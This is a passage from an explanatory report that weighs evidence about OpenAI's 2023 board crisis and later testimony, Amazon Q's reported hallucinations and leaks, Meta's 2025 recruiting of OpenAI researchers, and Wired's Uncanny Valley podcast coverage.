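Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman denied in court that he had created a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

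If these accounts are accurate, Shear's statement that the firing was not about a specific safety disagreement was true but misleading, because directors can do little to oversee safety when they can't rely on what they are told about safety reviews.

The testimony also supports Newton's criticism of how the board acted. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the memo's claims. He wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he once ran, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This weakens the memo more than the board's whole case,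 since Toner had learned of the GPT-4 approvals separately.

Newton had reported a different reason for the haste, that the directors wanted to act before Altman could organize against them. Sutskever's evidence fits this too. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. But the directors rushed only at the end. Farrow and Marantz (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, their New Yorker investigation, that the directors had been talking in secret for weeks. The directors apparently spent very little of that time planning what to tell the staff.

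Their silence is easier to understand now, because much of their evidence came from Murati and fully explaining the decision could have exposed her. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced the decision, and that she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati says she had to hold the company together. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

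Newton had written that the board could never have won, even if it had communicated well. Toner's testimony makes that less certain. If Murati had told employees on the Friday what she had told the directors, some of them would surely have hesitated to sign. She might still have failed to save the board, because Microsoft's offer let employees leave without risking their careers.

That offer also matters for the hardest question in the dispute, whether the board should have been willing to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors the company would collapse without Altman and that this would go against the mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but did not think this was one.

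Newton's view that the directors also had to protect the institution was more practical than Toner's. Toner had a good argument in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should not preserve a company that makes it dangerous. But if OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, most of its staff would have carried on its work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone.

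He was too pessimistic about OpenAI's funding. On that Monday he found it extremely hard to see how the company could raise the money it needed. After Altman returned, investors kept investing, and by spring 2026 they valued the company at $852 billion. The employees did not stay as united. Murati and Sutskever both left in 2024, and Meta hired away a number of researchers in 2025.

No later account contradicts the report that the old board had considered Taylor. Newton also counted the new board as an achievement of the old directors, but later evidence makes it look less impressive. Field reported that Altman texted Murati during the crisis that he and Nadella had rejected a board lineup D'Angelo was trying to arrange. A speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* described Nadella as "instrumental" in choosing the new board. Taylor may have got the seat because he was acceptable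 to both sides.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with it. In 2024 the company dissolved both her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control.

Newton had warned that the findings of the promised investigation might never become public. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which produced no written report and briefed only Summers and Taylor, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow pointed out that the same firm's published reports on Enron and WorldCom ran to hundreds of pages.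 The inquiry cleared Altman, and he rejoined the board.

Altman has described the episode as a failure of governance. He said on a podcast quoted by California Insider that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

### Amazon's chatbot Q

On December 1, 2023, ten days after Altman's return, Platformer published *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview*, which quoted employees' warnings from internal documents. Amazon, which was hurrying to catch up, had announced Q, a chatbot for businesses, three days earlier and was promoting it as more secure than consumer products such as ChatGPT.

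According to the documents, Q was having severe hallucinations, in which a language model presents false answers as fact, and was revealing internal discount programs, unreleased features and the locations of Amazon's data centers. One employee rated the problem "sev 2", serious enough to page engineers at night and keep them working through the weekend. Another document warned that Q might give out-of-date security advice that put customers' accounts at risk.

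Amazon first said that employees were giving feedback through the usual channels and that it had identified no security issue from that feedback. After publication, it told Platformer, "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information." It also denied the leak to Business Insider.

The documents show that some employees were alarmed, but they don't establish whether Q leaked anything. A chatbot that hallucinates can invent a data center's address, and Platformer did not publish any of the answers or say that anyone had checked them against real confidential information. The warning about false answers is easier to believe, though less remarkable. Platformer noted that the risks in the document on hallucinations were typical of large language models, all of which gave wrong or inappropriate answers some of the time.

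## Wired: OpenAI, the contest for researchers and the Uncanny Valley podcast

At Wired, Schiffer became an editor who also reports. She leads the business reporters and editors in the US and the UK from the West Coast. The staff note that Roush reproduced describes their subject as the "exploits and foibles of Silicon Valley's companies and characters". An editor can commission or improve a story without getting a byline, so a Wired scoop about OpenAI is not necessarily Schiffer's. For example, Maxwell Zeff wrote the report that Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, was leaving OpenAI, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. But Techmeme's *Memo* credits Schiffer alone with a June 2025 report on how OpenAI was trying to keep its researchers from leaving for Meta.

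### Why Meta wanted OpenAI's researchers

Meta was falling behind in AI. Its newest Llama language models had disappointed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to start again with a small group of elite researchers. Shibu (2025) reports in *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* that he planned to hire about 50 people to work on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems. As part of the deal, Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run the new group, called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

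Meta could afford the computers, but few people knew how to get the best results from them. Industry insiders estimate that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide could advance the most capable language models on their own, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*, though this can only be a rough guess. AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, so researchers who change jobs take with them valuable knowledge of what worked and what failed. California generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI had to persuade its researchers to stay.

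In about two weeks in June 2025, Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers. The first four were Trapit Bansal, who had worked at OpenAI since 2022, and Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up its Zurich office. On Friday, June 27, Meta signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reported that these last four had worked on some of OpenAI's most important models, including o1 and o3.

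### Mark Chen's memo

The next day Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, sent staff a Slack message, which Schiffer obtained. Chen said he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to employees who had offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or revising pay, and looking for other ways to reward its best people. He would fight to keep everyone, he said, but not "at the price of fairness to others".

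This promise was hard to keep. Matching Meta's offers only for the people Meta wanted would reward them for talking to a competitor and annoy equally good colleagues who had not done so. It would be enormously expensive to raise everyone's pay to the same level. Chen did not explain in the memo how he would choose between these options.

The message also included notes from seven other OpenAI leaders, who urged staff to speak to their managers if Meta approached them. One leader wrote that employees who received "exploding offers", which expire unless the candidate accepts quickly, should tell Meta to back off because "it's not nice to pressure people in potentially the most important decision".

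The timing worried them too. Some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week, and OpenAI was about to close most of its operations for a week so they could rest. One leader warned that Meta would use the break to press people into deciding "fast and in isolation". Adam Goldberg, a product manager, said OpenAI had planned the break and wanted everyone to stop at once so nobody felt left out. The week off was probably not a concession to people thinking of leaving, though it suggests that executives knew their staff were tired. The 80-hour figure is harder to interpret because it is a maximum and applies only to "some" employees.

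Chen also told researchers that OpenAI had become too absorbed in regular product launches and short-term comparisons with competitors, when its real goal was artificial general intelligence. He called this goal the "main quest" and the skirmishes with Meta a "side quest".

Chen, OpenAI's head of research, partly shared Newton's 2023 criticism of the company's rush to release products. But Newton worried that the rush made OpenAI less careful, while Chen worried that it distracted researchers from building more powerful systems. In the quoted parts of the memo, Chen did not promise to slow that work down or spend more on safety. He was also trying to keep researchers who had other offers. Many of them would rather work on a new idea than get a product ready for launch, so his promise was partly a job benefit, like pay.

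The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders told their staff and how seriously they took the departures. It is less reliable about Meta's behavior, because everyone quoted in it was trying to stop people from going there. On a podcast in December 2025, Chen said that Zuckerberg had cooked soup himself and delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire. Chen had started taking soup from a Korean restaurant to people he hoped to recruit from Meta.

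### The $100 million offers

By the time Chen wrote, the two companies were arguing in public about money. Altman had said on his brother's podcast that Meta was making giant offers to "a lot of people on our team", with "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". People inside OpenAI also told reporters that some offers exceeded $100 million.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, denied it at a staff meeting, which also leaked. He called Altman dishonest and, in a fuller version of his remarks quoted by Siegler, said "it's just a lie". He told employees that the market was hot but "not that hot". He said Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles, and that the money was "all these different things" rather than a signing bonus. Beyer, one of the Zurich recruits, wrote on X that reports of a $100 million bonus for him and his two colleagues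 were "fake news", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025).

*$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, compares the competing accounts. Siegler writes that a week before Altman spoke, the New York Times had reported packages of seven to nine figures, so Altman did not invent the scale of the offers. The Wall Street Journal also reported $100 million packages. The Information described offers that combined a cash bonus of at least $10 million with at least $10 million in stock each year. An offer of $20 million in cash and $20 million a year in stock would total $100 million over four years, without a $100 million bonus.

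It would also make little sense for Meta to pay so much in advance because, as Siegler pointed out, a new employee who already had the money could leave as soon as the job became unpleasant. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* explains that the packages consisted of a salary, a signing bonus and Meta stock. The stock usually depended on performance, and employees might have to wait longer than the standard four years to receive all of it. Anyone who left early could lose the stock they hadn't yet received, and the final value could depend on Meta's share price.

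Altman was therefore probably wrong about the bonuses but right that Meta had offered some people around $100 million. Bosworth disputed the form of the payment and how many people would get it, but he never gave his own figure. Beyer's statement doesn't settle the matter either, since he could speak only for the Zurich group, and Meta may have made its largest offers to people who turned them down.

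The number of people who received such offers is less clear. The New York Times reported in one article that Meta had made more than 45 offers to OpenAI researchers, and in another that Meta had contacted more than 45, that some got formal offers and that at least one offer was as high as $100 million. The second version is narrower and more plausible, and it makes Altman's "a lot of people" seem exaggerated, at least for offers of that size.

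Both men had reasons to choose their words carefully. Bosworth was addressing employees who earned far less than the new recruits and might well resent it. His own pay package was just under $24 million a year, so a $100 million offer spread over four years would have paid a researcher about as much as one of Meta's top executives. By mentioning the number in public, Altman could cause trouble inside Meta and make anyone who left OpenAI look greedy.

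Bosworth said that OpenAI was countering Meta's offers and so helping to create "a small market" for these researchers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Chen's memo supports this claim, since OpenAI could hardly revise its pay in response to Meta without bidding up the price of researchers.

At the start of July, Schiffer published two more reports in Wired with details of Meta's offers. Siegler compared Meta's terms to the offer in *The Godfather* that nobody can refuse, and was surprised that everyone seemed to have refused so far.

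### Altman's reply to staff

Zuckerberg then announced the members of Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Altman responded in a Slack message to OpenAI's staff, which Wired saw. *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the message at length. Altman admitted that Meta had hired "a few great people" but said it had failed to get its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". He said he had lost track of how many people from OpenAI Meta had tried to hire as its chief scientist. He predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta's methods would cause deep cultural problems at the company.

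In the same message, Altman also appealed to mercenary motives, telling employees that OpenAI's stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay throughout the organization, not just for people Meta had approached. Jackson mocked the double standard. She had a point, but people can believe in their work and still want to be paid properly. Altman's argument was weaker where he suggested that the researchers who left were less devoted to the mission than those who stayed, because employees whose OpenAI shares are rising quickly also have a strong financial reason to stay.

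His claim about the quality of the recruits is also doubtful. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI developer, called the departure of the four senior researchers a "huge loss" in a tweet he later deleted. Chen would hardly have compared the departures to a burglary if everyone who left had been easy to replace. But Chen said in December that Meta had approached half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined. If so, Meta hired important researchers but failed to get many of the leaders it wanted most. Chen is not neutral, and he did not name the people who refused.

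### What became of the recruits

Within about two months, Meta's new laboratory grew from Zuckerberg's small group of highly paid researchers into a large corporate department. In August 2025 the company folded its entire AI organization, which employed thousands of people, into Meta Superintelligence Labs. It created four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all reported to Wang. Fortune (2025) reported that executives were expected to leave and that Meta was closing at least one team.

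Some of the recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Zhao, who had helped develop ChatGPT, also threatened to quit Meta and even signed the paperwork to go back. Four people familiar with the matter said Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist. Meta's spokesperson replied that Zhao had co-founded the laboratory and led its science from the start. The two accounts could both be true, since Zhao could have been doing the job already and still threatened to leave before he got the title. His appointment weakens Altman's joke about Meta's search for a chief scientist, because Meta gave the post to someone who came from OpenAI.

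Money did not always keep people at other companies either. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for her start-up, Thinking Machines, in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, left for Meta later that year. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up lost five more people in January 2026, including Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who returned to OpenAI. By then reports put Meta's largest offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and even in the billions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $1 billion for his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, but Daniel Gross, a co-founder, left for Meta.

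OpenAI was therefore poaching staff as well as losing them, and may always have done both. It was hiring from a company founded by one of its former executives, just as Meta had hired from OpenAI. A researcher with an offer from one laboratory could use it to get more money, a better title or more computing power from another.

Disagreements about research also mattered, and higher pay does little for someone who thinks the company has chosen the wrong approach. Zeff reported in Wired that Tworek was leaving OpenAI after the company sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction. Chen had told staff in the memo to concentrate on the main quest, but senior researchers could still disagree about how to pursue it.

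### Uncanny Valley

Schiffer also discusses the industry on the podcast Uncanny Valley. On Thursdays its hosts talk about recent events in Silicon Valley, and other episodes are often interviews. Schiffer originally hosted the Thursday discussions with her Wired colleagues Lauren Goode and Michael Calore. By November 2026 she was appearing with Brian Barrett, her manager at Wired, and Leah Feiger. The show often draws on the magazine's reporting, so a host may be explaining a colleague's scoop.

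Several episodes in 2026 concerned Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In one, the team discussed what was at stake for Anthropic after it sued the US Department of Defense, according to WIRED. On October 29 the panel discussed the company's plan to sell shares to the public, in an episode with "doomer IPO" in its title. "Doomer" is Silicon Valley slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. The hosts sorted their findings from Anthropic's filing into green, yellow and red flags, and presented the sale as a test for the AI industry and the whole US economy (WIRED, 2026). These were the panel's joint judgments rather than Schiffer's alone.

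The same episode included a Wired scoop about a defense contractor who connected a commercial account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a secure Pentagon system and exposed sensitive information. This was a more ordinary AI risk than the word "doomer" suggests, because it came from an employee giving a tool access it should not have had.

Two weeks later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was investigating its chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a businesswoman who, US intelligence said, worked for China's security ministry. Schiffer had a more distinct role this time, taking listeners through who had known what and when, and discussing what the situation meant for the AI industry and the economy. Nvidia was on course to lose more than $470 billion in market value in two days.

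After Huang resigned, Schiffer, Barrett and Feiger recorded a bonus episode about how Nvidia's board had turned against its founder and whether competitors would benefit. OpenAI's directors had tried to remove Altman in 2023 and failed within five days. But Nvidia's directors could explain their case to investors much more easily, because the scandal had visibly hurt the share price.
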